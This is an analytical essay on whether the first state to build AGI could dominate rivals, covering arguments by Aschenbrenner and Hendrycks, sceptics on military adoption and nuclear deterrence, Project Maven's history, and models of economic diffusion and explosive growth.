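# Arguments that AGI would not confer decisive national strategic advantage

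## What it would take for AI to give one state dominance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. Some strategists and AI executives, most of them American, believe that the first state to build either one could dominate every other state. Their critics, mainly political scientists and nuclear weapons specialists, think a state could have AGI and benefit from it but still be unable to impose its will on a well-armed rival. Few of these critics base their argument on AGI being impossible or distant.

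The usual term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". The size of the lead required depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's online encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a dominant state may need to be safe from any attack that others can mount, now or later.

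The idea became a policy argument in 2024. Mateusz, who analysed it for the research group Convergence Analysis, attributes most of the change to two essays, one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and one by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

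The leader is the state with the most advanced AI, and a follower is a rival that chooses to stay close behind rather than compete for the lead. Lead time is how long the follower needs to match the leader's current AI capability. Conversion time is how long a state needs to turn an AI capability into fielded weapons or economic output. In a fast takeoff, AI advances from roughly human level to far stronger within months because AI is improving AI, so a state only a few months behind could have much weaker AI.

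### The case that a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner made the strongest form of the claim in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, and he expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of such a gap in battle with the 1991 Gulf War, in which, he says, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, lost over 3,000 tanks and had 20,000 to 50,000 dead, while the coalition lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead.

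If a century of technological progress happens in a decade, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of technology, and a lead of two or three years would roughly reproduce the gap between the coalition and Iraq in 1991. But the Gulf War is much weaker evidence that such a lead would allow world domination, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition left its government in place.

Aschenbrenner also argues that AI would give the leading state an industrial advantage. Once AI solves robotics, he expects robot factories to multiply, the state's economy to grow by tens of percent a year, and its factories to produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He argues that the state could also counter a rival's nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, mouse-sized drones could infiltrate and sabotage the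 rival's nuclear forces, and the factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. With a couple of years' lead, he thinks, a state could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties".

Aschenbrenner's boldest claim is that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of months could plausibly be decisive. At ten years of progress per year, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of progress. Rivals routinely live with gaps of that size, so faster invention alone would not make the lead decisive. He relies instead on what the AI itself could do. In those months the leader would go from roughly human-level systems to substantially superhuman ones. It might then use them, before any wide deployment, to shut down a rival's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms, or develop targeted bioweapons. The claim therefore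 depends on a fast takeoff and on weapons that need little manufacturing. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down", but he thinks a decisive advantage would not require godlike advances.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. An AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's critical infrastructure would be enough, and exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices or next-generation drones might be. A "strategic monopoly" would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. That would take something like the ability to reliably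 find submarines at sea or pinpoint every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stopped any return strike.

In their account, the monopoly would come from an "intelligence recursion", AI research that runs without humans. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, then 10,000 copies of it. Even if all that labour sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that believers expect the resulting gap to be permanent because, once AI does the research, the state with the better AI also improves faster, so a small initial lead can only grow. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, lists the same mechanism among the reasons for concern and notes that chip production and algorithms have many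 orders of magnitude left to improve.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not recommend trying for the monopoly. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close, and they judge that if AI were improving itself at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default". A state gains no advantage over others from a superintelligence it cannot control, and most advocates of racing say little about this condition.

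A more official version of the concern comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a list of five national security problems in February 2025, and Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a Senate subcommittee that March. Two of the five concern dominance. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", and it might shift the balance of global power by changing the building blocks of military competition, such as the contest between hiding forces and finding them, or between precision and mass. (The other problems are amateurs building weapons of mass destruction, AI systems acting as independent agents, and instability caused by the race itself.)

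Mitre's example of a "wonder weapon" is a cyber strike that disables the victim's ability to strike back in cyberspace. This is more modest than the phrase suggests, because the victim would still have its missiles and submarines. On the shift in global power, he stresses that adopting a technology well has mattered more in the history of military innovation than making the breakthrough first, which is close to the sceptics' view.

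### From a lead in AI to political control

Between having the best AI and dominating the world lie several steps, and a decisive advantage requires all of them:

1. Better AI must yield better weapons, or much more economic output.
2. The leader must field those weapons at scale, or turn the extra output into forces.
3. These forces must cancel the rival's means of retaliation, above all its nuclear weapons.
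4. The leader must turn military superiority into political control.
5. It must do all this before the rival catches up or finds an answer.

Designing a superb weapon and having one are separate steps, though they are easy to confuse. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that AGI would be an information technology, which has military effect only when somebody connects it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a water plant. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, makes the same point about drone swarms in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Even if AGI had a brilliant idea for a swarm, people would still have to build the factories and settle many small policy questions, and the armed forces would have to make thousands more decisions before they could use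 it. Cyber attack may be the exception, since software doesn't need a factory.

Whether a military advantage is decisive depends mostly on whether the rival can still retaliate. A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. To cancel a rival's second-strike capability, the leading state needs either a near-perfect defence or a disarming first strike, which destroys or disables the rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises behind the race to superintelligence for the sake of argument. They conclude that superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrents and the leap in military capability were extremely rapid. If the gains came gradually, other states could run their own projects and keep rough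 parity.

What counts as political control is unclear, and advocates can fairly reply that the leader need not govern its rival. Amadori and colleagues describe the goal as forcing all other AI programmes to stop, by threat or attack, which would permanently secure the leader's position. Aschenbrenner hopes for a bargain in which the leader promises not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and shares the peaceful benefits, and the rivals accept limits on superintelligence. These demands are narrower than occupation, but a nuclear-armed government might still regard them as a matter of survival, so the problem of retaliation remains.

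Time runs through everything. Suppose the follower is one year behind in AI and both states need five years to convert. The leader fields its new forces in year five and the follower fields the same in year six, which leaves the leader one year of superiority. In general:

window of superiority = lead time + follower's conversion time − leader's conversion time

Slow conversion delays both sides equally, so it does not close the window by itself. It does give the follower about five years of warning in which to copy the weapons, build something that defeats them, or sabotage the project. For the last four of those years, the follower has AI as good as the AI the leader began with. A follower with better factories, able to convert in four years, would face no gap at all. The advocate's best answer is that under a fast takeoff, the leader keeps designing new weapons while the follower is still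 responding to the old ones. Even a short window may also be long enough.

### Large advantages and decisive ones

The main sceptical arguments each concern a different step, so conceding one step need not settle the matter. Fearon accepts, for the sake of argument, that AGI might bring massive economic growth, but he denies that growth would let a state take territory from a nuclear-armed enemy. He means this to hold even for superintelligence. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, addresses a later step. He argues that even if one country gained a reliable nuclear monopoly, which he considers highly unlikely, it might struggle to turn that into victory in everyday disputes, and the obstacles to outright hegemony would remain. As evidence, he cites the frequent struggles of nuclear powers against non-nuclear opponents, and the failure of the United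 States in Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a shortage of force.

If, for illustration, each of the five conditions had an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in three. Someone who finds every step likely can therefore still think a decisive advantage unlikely. This calculation is less persuasive than it seems, however, because the conditions share causes. A very fast takeoff would improve the leader's odds on weapons, nuclear targeting and timing all at once. A commenter on the online essay *National security is not international security* allowed that superintelligence would quickly become the defining factor in military power if takeoff were very fast, armed forces absorbed the technology exceptionally quickly, and extra offensive capability cost almost nothing. The same commenter doubted that it would be so cheap, at least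 for the first couple of years. The sceptical arguments are therefore partly independent, and the degree of independence depends on how fast events move.

Evidence that AI will give the leader a large advantage is not automatically evidence that the advantage will be decisive. Mateusz separates whether any AI could confer a decisive advantage from whether the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment. He argues that becoming merely much more powerful than China would not be enough. He describes a wide middle ground in which a state might gain real leverage in negotiations, or the ability to win a war at heavy cost, without coming near domination. Most of Aschenbrenner's examples, including the Gulf War, would also fit there.

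Other sceptics concentrate on a single step. Edward Geist of RAND, who wrote *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), thinks AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike possible. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, share this doubt. But in an interview with Rodriguez for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, they said that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it could make a state unrivalled in its power to coerce others. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could undermine deterrence, so the question remains open. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, works on the economic side. Katzke and Futerman cite his work with Allan Dafoe on electricity for the view that a technology which spreads gradually need not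 give the first state a decisive military advantage.

Several of these people expect AI to matter enormously. Geist argues that it could have a huge impact on deterrence even if retaliatory forces stay survivable. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, treats preparing for transformative AI as a serious task for governments. Fearon worries more about terrorists and small groups than about a conquering state, because he expects AGI to put weapons of mass destruction and the tools of mass subversion into many more hands. Weisiger thinks advanced AI might make a well-supplied defensive position even harder to take, which would be a large military change in favour of defenders.

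## How long armed forces take to make use of new AI

Before a state can use better AI against a rival, its armed forces have to absorb it. Absorption makes up a large part of conversion time, and it would take years even if factories could produce equipment instantly. Political scientists have studied it for battleships, aircraft carriers, radio and much else, so sceptics have more historical evidence for this argument than for most of their others.

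### From a working model to a changed force

An AI model that finds missile launchers in satellite images may work well in the laboratory, but an armed force must take several more steps to put it into use. The model first needs the images, which sit in separate databases, often in formats that suit a single programme, and the offices that own them may refuse access. Somebody must then install the model on the classified networks that analysts use, and a security official must sign an authorisation to operate. Testers must find out how often the model errs, and in what conditions. Contracting officers must buy it and keep buying it, which in the United States usually means making it a "program of record", a formally approved acquisition programme in the defence budget.

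Once a force has an AI tool, it needs specialists to maintain it, units for them to serve in, and promotions that keep them from leaving if it is to use the tool well. It needs doctrine on when a commander may rely on the model. It also needs new command arrangements, because if the model finds a launcher in two minutes and approval to strike takes two hours, the launcher will have moved. Many of these steps depend on earlier ones. Doctrine writers learn from exercises, exercises require trained units, and units can't train with the tool until they have it.

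Training can also lead people to trust AI too much. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office from 2022 to 2024, discussed this in the Texas National Security Review podcast episode *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). His research with Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust algorithms, people who knew a little trusted them too much, and people who knew more judged them better. A force that rushes to give everybody AI may therefore make its staff more dangerous to themselves for a time. Horowitz thinks armed forces can fix this with education and standard procedures.

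### What earlier technologies suggest

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argued that how a military innovation spreads and who gains from it depend on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation must change to use it. He called this adoption-capacity theory. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Carrier warfare required both heavy spending and major reorganisation. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals were committed to the battleship and at first used carrier aircraft mostly as spotters for its guns. The American and Japanese navies saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed, and most other countries turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles or relied on an alliance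 with the United States. Suicide bombing is cheap, yet the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz's explanation is that older, successful organisations find it harder to change.

Slow adoption only partly supports the sceptics' case. An innovation that is hard to absorb also slows followers, so whoever masters it first keeps the edge for longer. Suppose the leader is one year ahead in AI and needs six years to turn it into military capability, while the follower needs eight. The leader then has three years of superiority, two of them because it is the better organisation. The theory does undermine the idea that a few months' lead in AI is decisive by itself, since differences in conversion time can easily be larger than that.

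In *Military Power* (2006), the American defence analyst Stephen Biddle puts even more weight on how armies fight. He argues that by 1914 firepower had become so lethal that moving in mass across open ground was suicidal. Armies have survived since then through what he calls the modern system: cover, concealment, dispersion, small units that manoeuvre independently while others suppress the enemy, and reserves in depth. Mastering these methods blunts much of the effect of better weapons, while an army that hasn't mastered them is fully exposed to those weapons and suffers more as they improve.

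Biddle tested this on battles where the equipment should have favoured one side and the fighting methods the other. In March 1918, the German offensive Michael succeeded even though conditions favoured the defence about as strongly as they ever have. In July 1944, the Allied offensive Goodwood failed to break out of Normandy even though conditions were close to ideal for the attacker. Data from three statistical databases supported the same conclusion, though none recorded fighting methods directly, so Biddle had to use proxies. He also simulated a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War in a Defense Department model, varying the technology and tactics in seven experiments. The results contradicted explanations based on equipment alone.

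Biddle's account weakens Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example, because it implies that the coalition's technology would have achieved much less against an army that fought well. But Biddle's evidence covers conventional war on land, and none of his cases involves a gap as wide as the one Aschenbrenner expects. The Gulf War also gives sceptics reason for caution, because it shows that experts can badly underrate an advantage. Even the closest pre-war estimate of American casualties was more than double the actual number, and most were more than ten times the actual number.

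Most research on military innovation deals with particular weapons. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, instead treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or the computer. Such technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and bring their full benefits only after other things change around them. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and made large gains only when they reorganised their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Industry began using dynamos in the 1870s, but their full effect on manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

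Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, and navies first used radio in war in 1904. By 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global radio network. Aircraft took longer. Their radios worked very badly in the First World War, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because captains had been masters of their ships at sea and senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority. Many forecasters wrongly expected electric death rays, and in 1904 Bradley Fiske, one of the US Navy's leading advocates of electricity, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

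Submarines, which have few uses outside war, spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. If AI mainly gave armed forces one narrow weapon, the submarine would be the better guide to how quickly they would adopt it.

Ding and Dafoe also argue that general-purpose technologies do not even out military power between states. The Russian army and navy paid for electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, but Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans knew its marching orders and took 100,000 Russian prisoners. Russia's submarines were close to the British standard, so general backwardness does not explain its failure with electrical technology.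 By the same reasoning, a state with a broad base of AI engineers may gain an advantage that is slow to arrive and hard to copy.

If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe offered this as a rough guide based on a single case, and they noted evidence that newer general-purpose technologies bring benefits sooner. The timetable already looks too slow for some uses of AI.

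### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with the analysis of drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir replaced it. The project started in the Pentagon's intelligence office, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2022 the Biden administration split it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Over these years the project produced the Maven Smart System, which gathers data from many sensors on one map, marks possible targets, ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them, and lets the user order the strike.

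In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller saving would be remarkable. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months. From this, CSIS infers about 80,000 users in May 2026, or just under 3 percent of the Pentagon's three million personnel, though some users work for intelligence agencies or allies, and many soldiers have no need of the system. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war on Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before.

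By March 2026 every US combatant command (a regional military headquarters) was using the Maven Smart System, Project Maven's main product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved all oversight of the system to the Chief Digital and AI Office and ordered officials to make it a program of record, with a permanent place in the budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) described that deadline as ambitious. The order came nine years after the project was founded, and after the system had been widely used in war.

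Maven's nine years is faster than the US Navy managed with radio, though most of Maven's growth came at the end. Maven was also an easy case, because software that sorts drone footage threatens nobody's career, whereas the American military declined to fund production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The Pentagon's larger plan, to link the sensors and weapons of all the services in a single network, dates from 2019 and is further behind. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the plan had no guiding framework. It also found that the services were duplicating one another's work, that restrictive data rules were hindering the work, and that staff knew little of what others had learned from experiments.

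### What the Pentagon has ordered and what auditors have found

The Pentagon's leaders largely accept the sceptics' list of obstacles. The AI strategy that the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued on 9 January 2026 calls for removing barriers in data sharing, authorisations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements not set by statute, and anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth also accepted that fitting AI into existing ways of working would not be enough, and told the services to redesign their procedures.

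Some of these orders are not new. A May 2021 memorandum had already required the services to keep catalogues of their data, and in January 2026 Hegseth was still telling them to hand the catalogues over. He said in a speech that month that too much of the data was "stranded" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

Changing models has also been difficult. Maven's language model came from Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company could forbid uses such as fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had relied on one vendor and that getting others onto classified systems took "a lot of work". The 30-day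 rule may be realistic for an unclassified chatbot but much harder to meet for the systems that matter most in a war.

GAO's reports point to a shortage of people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Pentagon. Some officials had trouble finding technical experts to judge bids, others could not work out what the AI would cost, and the agencies did not regularly collect lessons from one purchase for use in the next. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counted 378 AI uses across the Pentagon and found weak coordination and too few staff in the work of making AI safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the responsible office had filled three of its ten posts by February. An understaffed oversight office may not slow adoption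 at first, because tools can reach the field with fewer checks, but it may do so later if a visible failure makes commanders distrust them.

### China's armed forces

Public evidence on China is much thinner, partly because no equivalent of GAO publishes audits of its armed forces. Its 2017 national AI strategy called for a "first mover advantage", and its military calls the change it wants *zhinenghua*, or "intelligentisation". At the end of 2015 China created a Strategic Support Force to bring its space, cyber and electronic warfare units together, but in April 2024 it dissolved that force and divided the work among three new ones. Chinese forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have no recent combat in which to test new methods. Their experience with aircraft carriers suggests that they learn complex operations slowly. In 2018, after about two decades of work, the navy was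 only beginning to be good at carrier operations.

Under Ding and Dafoe's theory, a country has an advantage if it has many AI engineers and a large industry to draw on, and China has both. Nobody outside China can say with much confidence whether its armed forces would take more or less time than America's to make use of new AI, so it is also uncertain how long any military superiority would last.

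### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Advocates have a good reply to much of this history. People had to redesign factories around electric motors and write naval doctrine for the use of radio, but AI might do the equivalent work itself.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, can operate the software people already use, so a service may not need to rebuild eight databases if an agent can search all eight. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that before Maven, targeting ran across eight or nine systems and people moved detections from one to the next. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Agents could take over most of that labour without anyone losing a command. They could also write code to connect incompatible systems, draft contracts and prepare the evidence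 that certifiers ask for.

War also makes armed forces adopt new technology faster. It took the First World War, along with several acts of Congress and presidential orders, to make the US Navy embrace radio, and drone units in Ukraine have adapted far faster than peacetime forces usually do. But this speedup comes after the fighting starts, and the enemy speeds up too. A country that leads in AI and hopes to win before its rival can respond would have to reach wartime speed in peacetime, which Hegseth's orders are meant to achieve.

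AI could also help with planning and training. One Pentagon project uses AI to improve combat simulations, and another develops agents to help commanders manage battles. Biddle ran seven simulated experiments on one tank battle. An AGI might run millions, find better tactics and then tutor every officer in them, which would address the part of the problem that Biddle thinks matters most. But a simulation has to match reality. Biddle's was unusually good because researchers went to the battlefield straight after the war and recorded what each vehicle had done, and no such record exists for a weapon that nobody has used in combat. Horowitz points out that people also train on simulated data for events like a nuclear attack, so AI should be compared with the humans who did the job before.

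Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy would find. Opponents in war also learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect planner would often lose. He adds that many of the gains in speed would come from AI well short of AGI, so a country with slightly older models could already have most of those gains.

The most radical option is to leave the old armed forces largely alone and build a new force out of drones and agents, with few people. This force would have no careers to protect, and a software update could change its doctrine. Horowitz's findings lend this some support. The dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, which helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had no large old fleet to replace. A state that built such a force would avoid most of the absorption problem, and the speed of its factories would matter far more. But a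 follower could do the same, and might find it easier if it had less to lose.

AI would therefore save the most time on code, paperwork and instruction. It would save less where people cause the delay, such as an office that won't share its data, a certifier who won't sign, or a general who won't let a machine choose targets. Congress would still control the money and the statutes that Hegseth's board cannot waive. A frightened government could overrule most of these people within weeks, so Maven's nine years are probably a poor guide to how long a determined state with AGI would need. But that state might have good reasons to hesitate. Horowitz is fairly relaxed about letting AI fly an aircraft on a mission that humans have set, but he worries about a commander giving an algorithm control of a large campaign, where one accident could escalate the war. To get the full speed of AI, a state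 would have to give control of large campaigns to a system it had never used in a major war.

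## How AI spreads through economies, and whether an early lead lasts

A state that takes years to reorganise its armed forces around AI might still get rich from AI first and buy military superiority afterwards. This economic route also takes time, because firms have to find uses for the technology, pay for it, learn to use it and change how they work. A lasting economic lead also requires diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, to be fast inside the leading country and slow outside it, where it helps rivals.

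### What decided earlier shifts in economic power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues mainly that countries rise by adopting general-purpose technologies across many sectors, and that dominance in a few industries matters much less, according to Wellisz's summary for the IMF, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024). Ding was disputing older accounts of technology and power, in which a country rises by inventing first in a few new, fast-growing "leading sectors" and enjoying something like a monopoly in them.

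*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's historical cases and raises objections. Germany had star chemists and a dominant chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across many industries. In the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, which on the older theory should have put Japan ahead. But American businesses adopted computers faster and more widely, and the United States had the productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding credits "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce many ordinary engineers who can apply the new technology. This included night lectures at mechanics' institutes in Britain's industrial revolution and computer science degrees by the third industrial revolution.

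Ding judges that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI. China has quickly increased its research spending, scientific papers and patents, but it trails in software engineering skills and in its firms' use of digital technology. David Kang, one of the reviewers, objects to treating Japan as a precedent, since Japan had far fewer people than the United States. China has four times the American population and could match total American output with a quarter of the output per head. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's output reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now around 65 percent.

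This history only partly supports sceptics of a decisive advantage. It shows that inventing first did not settle which country came out ahead, and that a follower with better schools and a larger base of engineers could win. But Ding also thinks that technological revolutions move countries to the top, and that the best adopter keeps its advantage for a long time. Still, in none of his cases did the winner shut everyone else out. Germany, for example, lost the race to spread machine tools but remained a formidable power.

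The other difficulty is the long delay in Ding's mechanism between a technology's appearance and its effect on productivity. Daniel Drezner objects that power shifts would then begin decades before anyone could see them. He also points out that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication drives its diffusion. If it does, the decades of delay may not apply.

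### AI as a "normal" technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the delays will persist. They made this case in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and restated it later that year. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to behave like electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies, whose benefits and risks arrive when people deploy them.

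In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. A large language model is a capability, and an AI code editor built on it is a product. Early adoption comes when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation comes when software becomes so cheap that everyone can have their own. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell similarly distinguishes three achievements: improving the model, turning it into a good legal research tool, and getting law firms to adopt the tool en masse.

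Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, almost a year after their release. Use rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Individual habits change slowly but predictably. Organisations and laws are harder to change because many parties have to act together. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are widely recognised.

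Reliability also limits the spread of AI. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. The distinction matters to employers because an agent that gets nine invoices in ten right, but fails unpredictably on the tenth, still needs somebody to check all ten.

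They argue that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, does not change their conclusion, because many of the obstacles to using AI lie outside the AI and a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. This is true of a regulator's approval or a hospital's liability rules, but less true of learning curves, awkward software and unreliability, which better AI could reduce directly. Agents could also do much of the paperwork that slows armed forces.

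Fast progress in AI capabilities doesn't count against their view, because they expect capabilities to keep improving and the effects to lag. The fair test is what happens to work and output. Capabilities have improved sharply in the past year. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent.

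Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses has not jumped. It rose 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, which was at the low end of the range for the past two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*).

Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this contrast, but it is weak evidence for their view. The quarter ended in September, before Fable 5.2 came out, so the figure reflects less capable systems. Productivity statistics have also lagged before. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity figures, and the productivity boom came in the 1990s. Today's modest number could reflect a technology that is slow to affect the economy, or one that firms have only begun to use.

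Later evidence has weakened two of their other judgements. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. AI systems then took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction therefore still holds for teams, but only barely.

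In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In November 2026 the evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. That is a step toward research that runs without people, though still well short of it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff and deliberately do not describe what would follow one. Economists of explosive growth study that question.

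### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate economically without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Under ordinary exponential growth it could not, because if two countries both grow at 3 percent, the ratio between their outputs stays the same.

AGI might change this, because a country could spend its output on making more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output and so more labour. The growth rate itself would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson uses the equation

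Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. It follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is always k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If a leader starts with an output of 60, a follower starts with 40, and k is 1/1,200, the leader initially grows at 5 percent a year and the follower at 3.3 percent.

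| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 2 | 10% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 3 | 20% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 50% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 11 | 100% |
| 19.9 | 12,000 | 119 | 101 | 1,000% |

For the first fifteen years, the leader's advantage looks unremarkable. Most of the divergence comes in the last two years before year 20, when the formula gives the leader infinite output. No real economy can follow the formula that far. At year 19.9, the leader would be doubling its output every 18 days.

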